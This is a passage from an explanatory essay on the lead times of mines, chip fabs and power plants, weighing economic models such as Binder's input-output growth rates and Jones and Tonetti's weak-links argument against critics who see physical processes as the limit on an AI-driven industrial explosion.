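# Lead times of mines, chip fabs and power plants, and how far AI could shorten them

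## Stages of an industrial project and the meaning of lead time

The lead time of an industrial project is the time from its first step to its first output. For a mine, it starts when the deposit is discovered. Lead times are now disputed in forecasts of how artificial intelligence will affect the physical economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do humans' cognitive work at a competitive cost (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) could also run robots. If robots built more robots and factories, the economy could double its output roughly every year, instead of every few decades as it does today. This self-reinforcing growth is usually called an industrial explosion. But Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, a study for the data firm S&P Global, finds that the average time from discovery to production is 16 years for 232 mining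 projects, some of which have not yet opened. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about 65,000 times larger by the time a deposit discovered at the start produced its first ore.

One figure is a growth rate and the other is the duration of a single project, so they do not directly contradict each other. How much the sixteen-year duration limits the growth rate depends on what takes up those years.

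### From discovery to full output

Most large projects go through roughly eight stages: finding a site or deposit, design and studies, approval, finance, procurement (ordering equipment and materials), construction, commissioning and ramp-up. The Government of Québec's *Mineral Development Process* describes the process for a mine. Prospectors look for a mineralized zone, trench and drill it to learn its extent, and then estimate how many tonnes it holds. Laboratories test a few kilograms of ore on equipment unlike that used in industry. A pilot test then processes a few tonnes on industrial-type equipment, and a demonstration plant, a smaller version of the proposed one, can follow. The company also carries out up to three economic studies, each more reliable than the one before. The last, the feasibility study, is one on which a bank can reasonably base its lending decision. The company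 obtains permits and construction finance in the same phase as these studies, and starts building only after that phase ends.

Québec defines commissioning as the period in which the crew starts each installed machine and checks that it works as its manufacturer intended. Start-up comes next and lasts until the mine reaches 60% of its nominal capacity, when Québec counts it as a commercial operation. Ramp-up, the increase from first output to full design output, can continue well past that point. Measurements of how long the same mine took can therefore differ depending on which endpoint they use. Lead time, as defined above, ends at first output and so excludes ramp-up.

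### Sequence, overlap and the critical path

Some stages have to follow one another. Nobody can test a pump before it is installed, or estimate a deposit's tonnage before drilling it. Other sequences come from rules or financial caution. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2010) requires most of the department's projects above $50 million to go through five approvals: of the need, of the chosen solution and its rough cost, of a firm scope, schedule and budget, of the start of construction, and of the start of operations. Each approval requires that the previous phase was completed successfully. The department lets managers tailor this process by merging or phasing the approvals and running some processes concurrently.

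Mining companies overlap stages too. They carry out social and environmental work during the feasibility study, according to *Project Stage*, a set of definitions from the mining consultancy MinEx Consulting. The Government of Canada's *Environmental Code of Practice for metal mines* notes that detailed mine planning may begin before the feasibility studies end. A power plant's owner can also order a turbine before receiving the permit, but risks having no plant to install it in if the permit is refused.

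When stages overlap, their durations no longer add up to the length of the project. The earliest possible finish is instead set by the critical path, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, defines as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". Activities off that path have float, the amount of time they can slip without moving the end date.

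Suppose a power plant's permit takes 24 months and its detailed design takes 14. Both start on the same day, and construction can't begin until both are done. The design has ten months of float, so software that finished it in a week would not make the plant open any sooner. If the agency halved its review to 12 months, construction would start ten months earlier rather than twelve, because the design would now take longer than the permit and be on the critical path. Faster design could then save up to two more months, after which the permit would again determine when construction starts.

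Project managers have two standard ways to shorten a critical path, and GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists the side effects of each. "Crashing" means adding people or equipment to an activity. It costs more, and quality may suffer if the extra workers are inexperienced. "Fast tracking" means starting an activity before the one it depends on has finished, for example pouring foundations while engineers are still drawing the upper floors. A late change to the drawings can then make the foundations wrong. Cheap and competent AI labour would plausibly reduce both problems, since the extra workers would be neither scarce nor inexperienced, and redesign after a mistake would cost little. It would not shorten steps that extra workers can't speed up, such as waiting for concrete to harden.

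### What "lead time" can mean

In trade reports, "lead time" often covers three durations: the time a task takes, the time an order waits in a supplier's backlog, and the time before anyone decides to start.

Gas turbines show how far the first two can diverge. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports lead times of three years or more at Siemens Energy. (A gigawatt, GW, is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.) At the American maker GE Vernova, orders and reservations stood at 100 GW after the first quarter of 2026, when it shipped 4 GW, according to Industrial Info's *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*. At that quarter's pace of 16 GW a year, 100 GW would take a little over six years to clear. At the 24 GW a year that the company wants to reach by 2028, it would take about four.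 Neither figure measures how long a turbine spends in the factory, and a maker that doubled its output would halve the wait even if each turbine took just as long to build.

Backlogs also prompt manufacturers to add capacity. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding production, and that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market. So far, demand has outpaced this expansion. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company signed contracts for 21 GW in the quarter in which it shipped 4 GW. By July its backlog had reached 116 GW, and it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. More capacity could in principle clear a backlog, but new turbine factories and their suppliers have lead times too.

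The time before a decision is the easiest to overlook. A deposit can lie untouched for years because the metal price is low or its owner has better ones, and a lead time measured from discovery includes those years. According to MinEx Consulting, building a mine typically takes one to two years. Subtracting that from Manalo's 16-year average leaves roughly fourteen years for everything else, but the average does not separate years of work from years in which nobody was trying to open the mine. Some of those idle years would presumably disappear in a boom with high prices, even without new technology.

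### Latency and throughput

Engineers distinguish latency, the time one item takes to pass through a system, from throughput, the number of items that come out per year. Long latency delays growth, but growth can still be fast if enough projects run in parallel. For example, suppose every plant in a country takes ten years from start to opening, and the country starts one plant in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. No plants open for a decade, but after that the number opening doubles every year, just as the number of starts did ten years earlier.

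Something like this happens in ordinary industries. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all gone through periods of doubling about every two years. It estimates that a new factory takes one to two years to build. During those periods, manufacturers started building new factories before earlier ones had opened.

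Much of the dispute depends on where the inputs for new plants come from. In the imaginary country, the number of plants started in any year is 1,024 times the number completed that year (ten doublings), and all those starts need steel, machines and labour. A large existing economy can supply them for a while by diverting resources from other uses, which is how a small industry such as solar could grow so fast. But an industrial explosion eventually has to rely on its own output. If the steel for new plants must come from plants that are themselves unfinished, the ten-year latency begins to limit the growth rate instead of only postponing growth once. With a latency of two years, the ratio of starts to completions under annual doubling is only four. The durations therefore matter even for someone who thinks mainly in terms of throughput, and they matter most for goods that the expansion itself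 needs in bulk.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

If AI makes only part of a project faster, the rest of it limits the gain. Suppose the stages run strictly in sequence and a share *s* of the total time becomes *k* times faster. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, takes as long as before, and the accelerated share shrinks to *s*/*k*. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

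Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors. However large *k* becomes, the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*).

A hypothetical ten-year project takes two years for design, three for approval, two for procurement and three for construction. These round numbers are for illustration.

| Case | Design | Approval | Procurement | Construction | Total (years) | Speed-up |
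|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| Design takes no time at all | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Design ten times faster, construction halved | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 1.49 |
| Approval and procurement halved as well | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.38 |

Design is a fifth of the total, so *s* is 0.2, and a tenfold improvement leaves 8.2 years. Making design instantaneous would save only about ten more weeks. Halving construction time, a much smaller speedup, saves eighteen months. Once both stages are faster, approval and procurement grow from half of the schedule to three quarters. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a related argument about whole economies, in which tasks that improve slowly act as "weak links" and limit the growth from automating other tasks.

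The formula holds only if the stages do not overlap and changing one does not affect the others. Where stages overlap, speeding one up may save less time than the formula gives, or none, as in the power plant above. The formula can also underestimate the savings, because a better design can mean fewer mistakes to correct on site, and a complete, well-argued permit application may get through review sooner. Someone who expects large gains from AI can therefore accept every number in the table and still argue that better thinking shortens more than the "design" line. How much more depends on the kind of delay.

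### Four sources of delay

It helps to sort delays by cause as well as by stage. The first cause is thinking work, which includes interpreting drill results, drawing up plans, writing applications and scheduling crews. The second is the need for permission and money, which involves agency reviews, lawsuits, bargaining with local communities and lenders' decisions. The third is the supply of equipment and labour, such as a turbine maker's backlog or a shortage of electricians. The fourth is physical processes, such as concrete hardening or a furnace heating up. Each physical process has a physical floor, the shortest time that chemistry or physics allows for that step with a given method. A different method may have a lower floor.

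Several of these causes can affect the same stage. Approval depends mostly on permission, but it also includes a good deal of thinking work for environmental studies. Some of those studies need measurements across the seasons, which more intelligence cannot speed up. Construction time depends on both labour supply and physical limits.

A long lead time alone is therefore not evidence of a physical limit. *Physical limits to net-zero*, an essay on minerals and climate policy, calls the concentration of mine ownership a political problem and the concentration of long lead times "a physical one". Manalo, however, names permitting problems, including revoked permits, as the main reason that mines due to open from 2026 onwards are running late. That finding concerns delays past planned opening dates and does not explain all sixteen years, but it shows that some of a mine's lead time has little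 to do with physical limits.

The three main positions differ over what would still cause delays once AI had dealt with the thinking work. The first, which Binder and Forethought defend, is that robots would also relieve the shortage of labour and equipment, and the remaining delays would lengthen the doubling time to perhaps a year or two without preventing the explosion. The second is that physical processes set the pace, because working with ore bodies, running chemical reactions and testing new equipment take just as long however clever the people or machines in charge. The third is that approvals, finance and politics cause most of the delay. Manalo's account of mining supports this view, as does the Washington Examiner's *The AI boom is about to meet America’s old-fashioned infrastructure bust* (2026), which blames permits, power and water for stalled American data centres.

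## The case that automated industry could double in about a year

Binder starts from the point that a rich country today gains little from building factories faster than its workforce grows, because nobody would be free to staff the extra ones. The American economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital instead of adding to it. Robots that build more robots would remove the shortage of workers, and growth would then depend on how fast machines can build more of themselves and everything they need.

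The idea is older than today's AI systems. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind the article, Binder lists the economist Robin Hanson (2001) among those who reached similar growth rates by assuming full automation. Binder also cites Carl Shulman (2023) as someone close to AI development who expects much more radical change than the few percentage points of growth most economists forecast.

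### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In a Forethought note on the subject, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It follows each job through phone cameras and microphones, advises workers as they go, and plans how whole factories run. They guess that workers would become about twice as productive, that firms would become about three times as productive, and that output would double again as office workers moved into manual jobs. Multiplying these gains gives twelve, which they round to about ten. The gain happens only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

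The threefold gain for firms looks high. It comes from comparing average firms with firms two standard deviations better, a gap that ranges from 1.7 to 3.7 times in the underlying studies. Binder is more cautious about a similar gap in a later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, where a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. The rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. Tenfold output would also take far more materials and energy, which better instructions to workers would not provide.

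In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, would together be able to make all the parts that any of them needs, so no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and might double in number in days or weeks. The evidence for that speed comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson concedes in the comments under the note that these animals are an uncertain guide because they cannot rebuild an industrial economy. The claim that output could double in about a year concerns only the second stage.

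### Two estimates of robot doubling time

Forethought estimates the speed of the second stage in two ways. One compares the capital that manufacturers own with their yearly value added, which is the value of their output minus the goods and services they buy in. The note gives "$2.6bn" of value added and "$5.4bn" of capital for American manufacturing in 2022, but both figures should almost certainly be in trillions. The table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry*, in the Economic Report of the President (2025), lists manufacturing value added that year as $2.68 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) gives a total of $33.7 trillion for all private nonresidential assets. Manufacturing capital of $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 16% of that total, while $5.4 billion would be about 0.016%.

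The slip does not change the result, because only the ratio matters. At $2.6 trillion a year, producing another $5.4 trillion takes about two years. This calculation holds output constant over that time. If every new machine started work as soon as it was built, capital would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. The calculation also leaves out wear. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.38 a year and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years, close to the original two years.

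Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. They note that complex factories often take more than a year to build, and that their ratio ignores labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect running plants day and night to outweigh the labour cost. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

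Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night could work three times as many hours and, with expert direction, might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too optimistic, as the note explains. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker spreads that cost over many years. If the usual period is ten years and the robot population has to double in one, each robot's price must include ten times as much of the factory's cost. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Correcting for both lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and saving the cost of human thinking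 work brings it back to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the first. Their main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years".

Both estimates assume that all output goes into new capital. Davidson points out in the comments that only about 20% does today, and that doubling would take five times as long if that share stayed the same.

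### How an input-output table yields a growth rate

To reproduce their factories, manufacturers need ore, electricity and builders, and the industries that supply these need capital of their own. Binder's calculation covers this whole chain with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

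An imaginary economy that makes only steel and machines shows how the calculation works. In a year, one machine can produce either a tonne of steel or, given half a tonne of steel, one new machine. A tenth of the machines wear out each year. With 150 machines, the economy grows fastest if 50 make steel and 100 build machines. The 50 tonnes of steel are exactly enough for 100 new machines. Fifteen of these replace worn-out ones, and the other 85 enlarge the stock by 57%. If only 20 machines made steel, the economy could build 40 new machines, and the stock would grow by 17%. The economy's growth rate therefore depends on the mix of industries as well as on how productive each machine is.

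*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same logic to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017. Let *x* be the list of what each industry produces in a year. If people consume nothing and the economy does not trade, all output has one of three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *K*(d*x*/d*t*)

The table *A* gives the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. *K* gives the buildings and equipment that each industry must own per dollar of yearly output, so multiplying it by the growth in output gives the new capital required. *D* gives the yearly replacement of capital that wears out. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then d*x*/d*t* equals *gx*, and the equation becomes

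(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gKx*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The left side is what remains after the economy has covered its inputs and replacements. The right side is the new capital it needs in order to grow at rate *g*. Only one mix of industries solves this equation with positive output everywhere. Its growth rate is the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

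This growth rate is a maximum because it is calculated as if nobody consumed anything, every industry were the ideal size and new capital started work immediately. It applies only to the production methods in the tables, so better methods could raise it.

### Results with free and priced labour

The growth rate also depends on how many hours a day the machines run, since running them longer produces more from the same capital. Binder calculates the rate for four levels of use, first with free labour and then with robots and computing included as costs. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in years in brackets.

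| Use of plants | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.82) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

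Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could maintain machines faster than human crews, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. The calculation assumes machines wear out with age, regardless of how heavily they are used. If wear rose in line with output, the round-the-clock rates would be only about 2.5 percentage points lower. Tables for other rich countries give similar results to the American ones.

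A robot body is expected to cost $30,000. For computing, Binder relies on Joseph Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second could match a human brain. On that basis, one server, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers.

At these costs, making robots and running data centres account for only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Construction accounts for 19.5%, against 4.7% today, and machinery for 17.1%, against 1.1%. This is why even very expensive robots would not stop growth. The economy's capital, measured in years of net output, is the reciprocal of its growth rate. With free labour and plants used as much as they are today, buildings and machines other than robots and computers amount to 1/0.61, or 1.64 years. Robots and computing at the expected cost add about 0.15 years, which gives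 a growth rate of 0.56. At ten times that cost they add about 1.4 years, which brings the total to about 3.0 years and lowers the growth rate to 0.33.

That is still a large drop, about two-fifths. Binder plays it down in an article for general readers, describing the effect of a tenfold cost increase as not significant. Carlsmith's estimate has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, and a tenfold increase covers only one. If the same proportions held, robots and computing at a hundred times the expected cost would push growth below 0.1 a year. Binder answers that the cost of any given level of AI ability falls quickly from year to year, so if an automated economy began with expensive computing, it would probably not stay expensive for long.

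### Getting there from today's economy

The American economy's mix of industries is far from the one that would grow fastest. The country makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machines that make other machines. Binder models the shift to a faster-growing mix as a problem for a planner who decides what to build, using a simpler table of 71 industries. The planner must keep consumption at today's level, and new capital is assumed to start work immediately. Progress is measured by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every other industry needs energy. The results table gives the years from full automation until that output reaches two, four and eight times its starting level.

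| Scenario | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present use of plants | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Priced labour, present use of plants | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Priced labour, round-the-clock use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals double first, within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Energy is slowest because it is already a large industry, which leaves the planner less slack to redirect into it, and because power plants need a lot of capital. Once the economy has enough machinery, energy output grows faster. Its second doubling takes 1.4 to 1.9 years and its third takes 1.1 to 1.5, which is close to the maximum rate.

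The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. Suppose investors put a fraction *f* of national income *Y* each year into an automated sector that reinvests all its own output and grows at rate *r*. After *t* years its capital is

(*fY*/*r*)(e^(*rt*) − 1).

Once the exponential term is large, halving the share of GDP invested (*f*) delays reaching any given level of capital by only one doubling time. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%.

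With consumption fixed, investment's share of output in the round-the-clock case passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. No real country would hold living standards still for that long while output multiplied. If the savings rate stays near today's, energy output takes 3.8 years to double for the first time instead of 2.4. Construction delays, which these figures leave out, would add more time.

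### Objections and replies

All of these results assume full automation. If people still had to do some essential tasks, the supply of people would eventually limit output again. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could take over the ones that remain. If humans were still necessary for one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before industry needed more people. Binder expects AI to master the remaining tasks in the meantime. This argument is weaker if those tasks need rare skills, since an accountant whose job has been automated can't quickly become a specialist in repairing chip-making equipment.

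Broad categories can also hide a missing input. Advanced chips depend on specialised machines that print circuits onto silicon, but the tables count these in dollars along with much more ordinary equipment. Dividing the economy more finely raises the estimated growth rate slightly, from 0.71 with 71 industries to 0.79 with 398 in the round-the-clock case. Averaging across industries therefore does not seem to inflate the estimate, but even 398 categories may be too few to reveal one scarce machine. One reply is that chips are a small part of the capital that growth needs, so the economy would have the resources to expand chip production well ahead of everything else. Whether it could do so in practice depends on how far extra spending can speed up a complex industry, which an input-output table does not measure.

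A more physical objection is that energy could limit how fast industry grows. A reader of Forethought's note pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect as much energy as its manufacture used, so a factory that ran on solar power could not copy itself faster than its panels could. If all the panels' energy went continuously into making more panels, they could double in about 0.7 years at best with a one-year energy payback, and about 2.8 years with a four-year payback. Another reader replied that physics does not require payback to take that long, since some living plants double much faster. The objection still has force for present technology, and Binder's own figures support it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the round-the-clock growth rate would be 0.45 a year instead of 0.79 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the costs expected in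 2030, and 0.50 with nuclear power.

Keeping technology fixed at 2017 levels could make the growth estimate too high, because it leaves out the rising cost of extraction as the best deposits run out, or too low, because it leaves out every improvement in how people or machines make things. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* keeps to techniques that already exist or once did, and lets the automated economy choose among them. That economy could do without offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use methods that need more labour and less machinery. Old methods do surprisingly well by this measure, as the Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. It fell because firms replaced workers with machines, which makes sense only when workers are expensive.

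With these changes, Binder's central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months, even after allowing for shortened construction delays. Binder is most confident about removing offices and other things that exist only for human workers, which alone brings the rate to 0.88 a year. The gains from cheaper equipment and from substituting labour for machinery depend on much rougher guesses.

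Another objection applies even if all the arithmetic is right. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing a podcast interview with Binder, writes that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This seems right about the tables, which give the growth rate if AI could do all the work and owners reinvested most of the output, but no evidence on how likely either condition is. Binder argues separately that an explosion would probably happen, mainly because of competition. A country that banned the robots would soon fall behind one that allowed them, and a firm or state that reinvested little would lose ground to rivals that reinvested more. On this view, regulation would slow the build-out, but stopping it would require almost every country to refuse very large profits indefinitely. This argument depends on how governments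 and companies behave, so someone could reject it and still accept every growth rate in the tables.

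## The case that physical processes set the pace

Binder's growth rates assume that new capital starts producing almost immediately and that every industry can expand as fast as its inputs allow. People who doubt the industrial explosion on physical grounds question both assumptions. They can accept that AI will do all the thinking, and even that robots will do all the manual work, but still expect growth well below one doubling a year.

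The case rests on three claims. Some steps take time however skilled the engineer is. A shortage of one essential input limits output even when everything else is plentiful. And engineers learn how a complex process behaves mainly by running it, so even a better thinker has to wait for data.

### Steps that take calendar time

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), economist Matt Clancy and AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debate whether AI that can do most human work would make economic growth at least ten times faster for a decade or more. Clancy puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu puts it at 65%.

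One of Clancy's reasons is that research alternates between thinking and testing, and tests involve waiting for diseases to progress or for rockets to be built and launched. Amdahl's law implies that a team that spends nine months of each year thinking and three months running a test could complete at most four rounds a year, however fast its thinking became.

Besiroglu answers that a rich economy could run the tests side by side. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, studying the explosion and launching the next a year later. This would waste many rockets, but the results would be worth the expense in an economy short of test data.

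How much time parallel testing saves depends on the problem. Suppose engineers are looking for the right furnace temperature among 64 narrow ranges, and each test takes three months and shows whether the furnace was too hot or too cold. With one furnace, they can halve the remaining possibilities each time and finish in six tests, or 18 months. With seven furnaces, they need 14 tests but only two rounds, or six months. With 63 furnaces, they need only one round, or three months. But if the process has ten settings that affect one another, with eight options for each, there are about a billion combinations. That is too many to test at once, so the engineers have to use early results to decide what to test next.

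Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, describes a similar limit in an interview with the research group Epoch AI. However many engineers a firm sends to improve an assembly line, they can improve it only so much in five minutes. But he adds that large teams work inefficiently partly because each member understands only a small part of the project, and that AI systems that did the work of many people within a single mind could relieve that constraint.

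Besiroglu also expects experiments to be better designed, and simulations to make some of them unnecessary. Clancy finds these replies speculative and argues that the obstacles add up, even if no single one would prevent explosive growth.

In construction, a simpler way to avoid a wait is often to change the method. A builder who can't make concrete harden faster can order beams that harden in a factory while the crew prepares the site. The concrete takes just as long to harden, but that step is no longer on the critical path. A list of slow steps is therefore weak evidence about the length of a project unless there is also evidence that nobody can move or replace them.

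### Weak links

Even a quick step can limit growth if the economy cannot get enough of it. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which production requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, tasks combine only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. The higher σ is, the more an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti's main estimates use σ = 0.3.

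Take an economy with only two tasks, design (*D*) and assembly (*M*), which each account for half of its costs and start at one unit. Its output is

*Y* = (½*D*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*M*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The table shows output when AI expands design and assembly stays at one unit.

| Amount of design | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
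| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.55 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, doubling design adds 25% to output. Going from ten times as much design to an unlimited amount adds almost nothing, because assembly now limits output. Doubling both design and assembly would double output at any elasticity.

More generally, if tasks that make up a share *s* of costs become unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti apply this to thinking work that a remote worker could do, which they take to be a third of GDP, and get a gain of 19%. In an earlier draft they set σ at 0.5, which gave 50%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which replacing half of all inputs also adds 19%, which matches the formula if σ is 0.2. The conclusion that AI would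 add little therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can't measure directly.

There is some evidence that σ is low. Studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits on σ. They also point to computers, whose share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that its share rose.

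The model supports the physical argument less than it first appears to, because its weak links are tasks that people do. In the simulations, human performance at these tasks improves by only 0.5% a year. If machines continue to improve at their historical pace, income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. Growth explodes once machines can do every task.

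Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects robots to match typical human workers by about 2030. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. That is true if the economy can multiply every other input. If another essential input, such as energy or one specialised machine, stays scarce, the same formula applies to it.

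Running more projects in parallel can raise total output even if each one takes just as long, so a slow step is not necessarily a weak link. Anyone using the weak-links model to argue against an industrial explosion has to identify an essential input that robots could not expand quickly. Besiroglu proposes a demanding test for whether a raw material is such an input: the economy must depend on it, substitutes must be very hard to find even with advanced technology, and a huge effort must still fail to raise its supply about tenfold.

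People would also try to remove the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model come from a single general stock, whereas real firms would direct research at whichever task was holding them back. Clancy points out that firms have always had this incentive. Rising wages have encouraged them to automate for more than a century, and American growth has stayed at around 2% a year. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required expensive changes around them, while AI that could do everything a person can would automate many tasks at once. The historical record counts against the claim that an incentive to automate is enough to speed up growth, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that could replace workers completely, since none have existed.

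### Learning from running the process

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades. According to *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on their essay, researchers invent a method, companies develop products from it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Experience from later stages feeds back into earlier ones, so a laboratory can't complete the sequence by itself.

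In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so the speed of adoption limits innovation. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars. Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the American military research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Developers need many cars on the road to encounter rare situations, but can't safely deploy that many until the software handles those situations.

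Factories have similar problems. In chipmaking, a change to one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, and some faults appear only at full production volume. Clancy suggests that even a capable robot might learn some jobs no faster than a human apprentice, because the work produces information only at that pace.

Unlike apprentices, robots could copy what they learn to one another. A thousand robots doing the same job for a day would together collect nearly three years of experience, and each could receive all of it. This would help most with skills that improve through many short attempts. It would help less with faults that take months to develop, such as slow corrosion, because watching a thousand new machines for a day doesn't show what happens to one machine after three years.

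Copying an existing plant also requires much less learning than inventing a new one. Binder's main calculation uses only the production methods of 2017, so a delay in discovering better methods would not lower its growth rates. But automated factories would not be exact copies of today's, because robots would do jobs that people do now, using new tools and making different mistakes. Each early factory would have to work through those problems. The need to learn by doing is therefore a stronger objection to a fast start than to fast growth later, when most new factories would resemble ones that already worked.

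### A forecast for chip production

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung chip factory, or fab, in the United States has used these arguments to forecast how much AGI would speed up growth in chip output. The engineer assumes that AGI does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and estimates that over the next two to three years this would raise growth from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1%. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. At those rates, total output would double in eight to nine years instead of ten, and output of advanced chips in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

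The engineer expects AI to speed up planning, engineering and defect analysis. The remaining limits are the supply of equipment, the months that wafers spend in production, and waits during construction and testing. Capable humanoid robots would not change the forecast, because advanced fabs already automate everything except maintenance and repairs. Colleges can also train technicians faster than manufacturers could build millions of robots.

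Both ranges come from increasing the current growth rate by 20% to 30%, which the engineer describes as a guess from personal experience. The engineer says they are 70% to 80% confident in the analysis of what limits production today, and much less confident in the assumptions about what AGI could do.

The short horizon also makes a small effect likely. By the engineer's own figures, a leading fab takes two to four years to build, so construction has already begun on most of the new fabs that could produce chips within two or three years. Output could grow slowly over that period and much faster afterwards. The argument about robots mainly concerns work inside a finished fab, but in an industrial explosion robots would also build new fabs and the factories that equip them, where labour is a larger part of the job.

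The engineer lists five developments that would change the forecast:

- AI predicts a fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, without running real wafers.
- ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, goes from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- Someone finds a way to bring concrete to full strength in hours instead of weeks.
- A different method of printing chips makes ASML's machines unnecessary, and manufacturers can scale it up quickly.
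- History provides a case in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials in a complex industry.

The ASML condition is the most useful for the wider dispute because meeting it would show that organisation had limited the supply of a very complex machine more than physics had.

### Estimates for particular technologies

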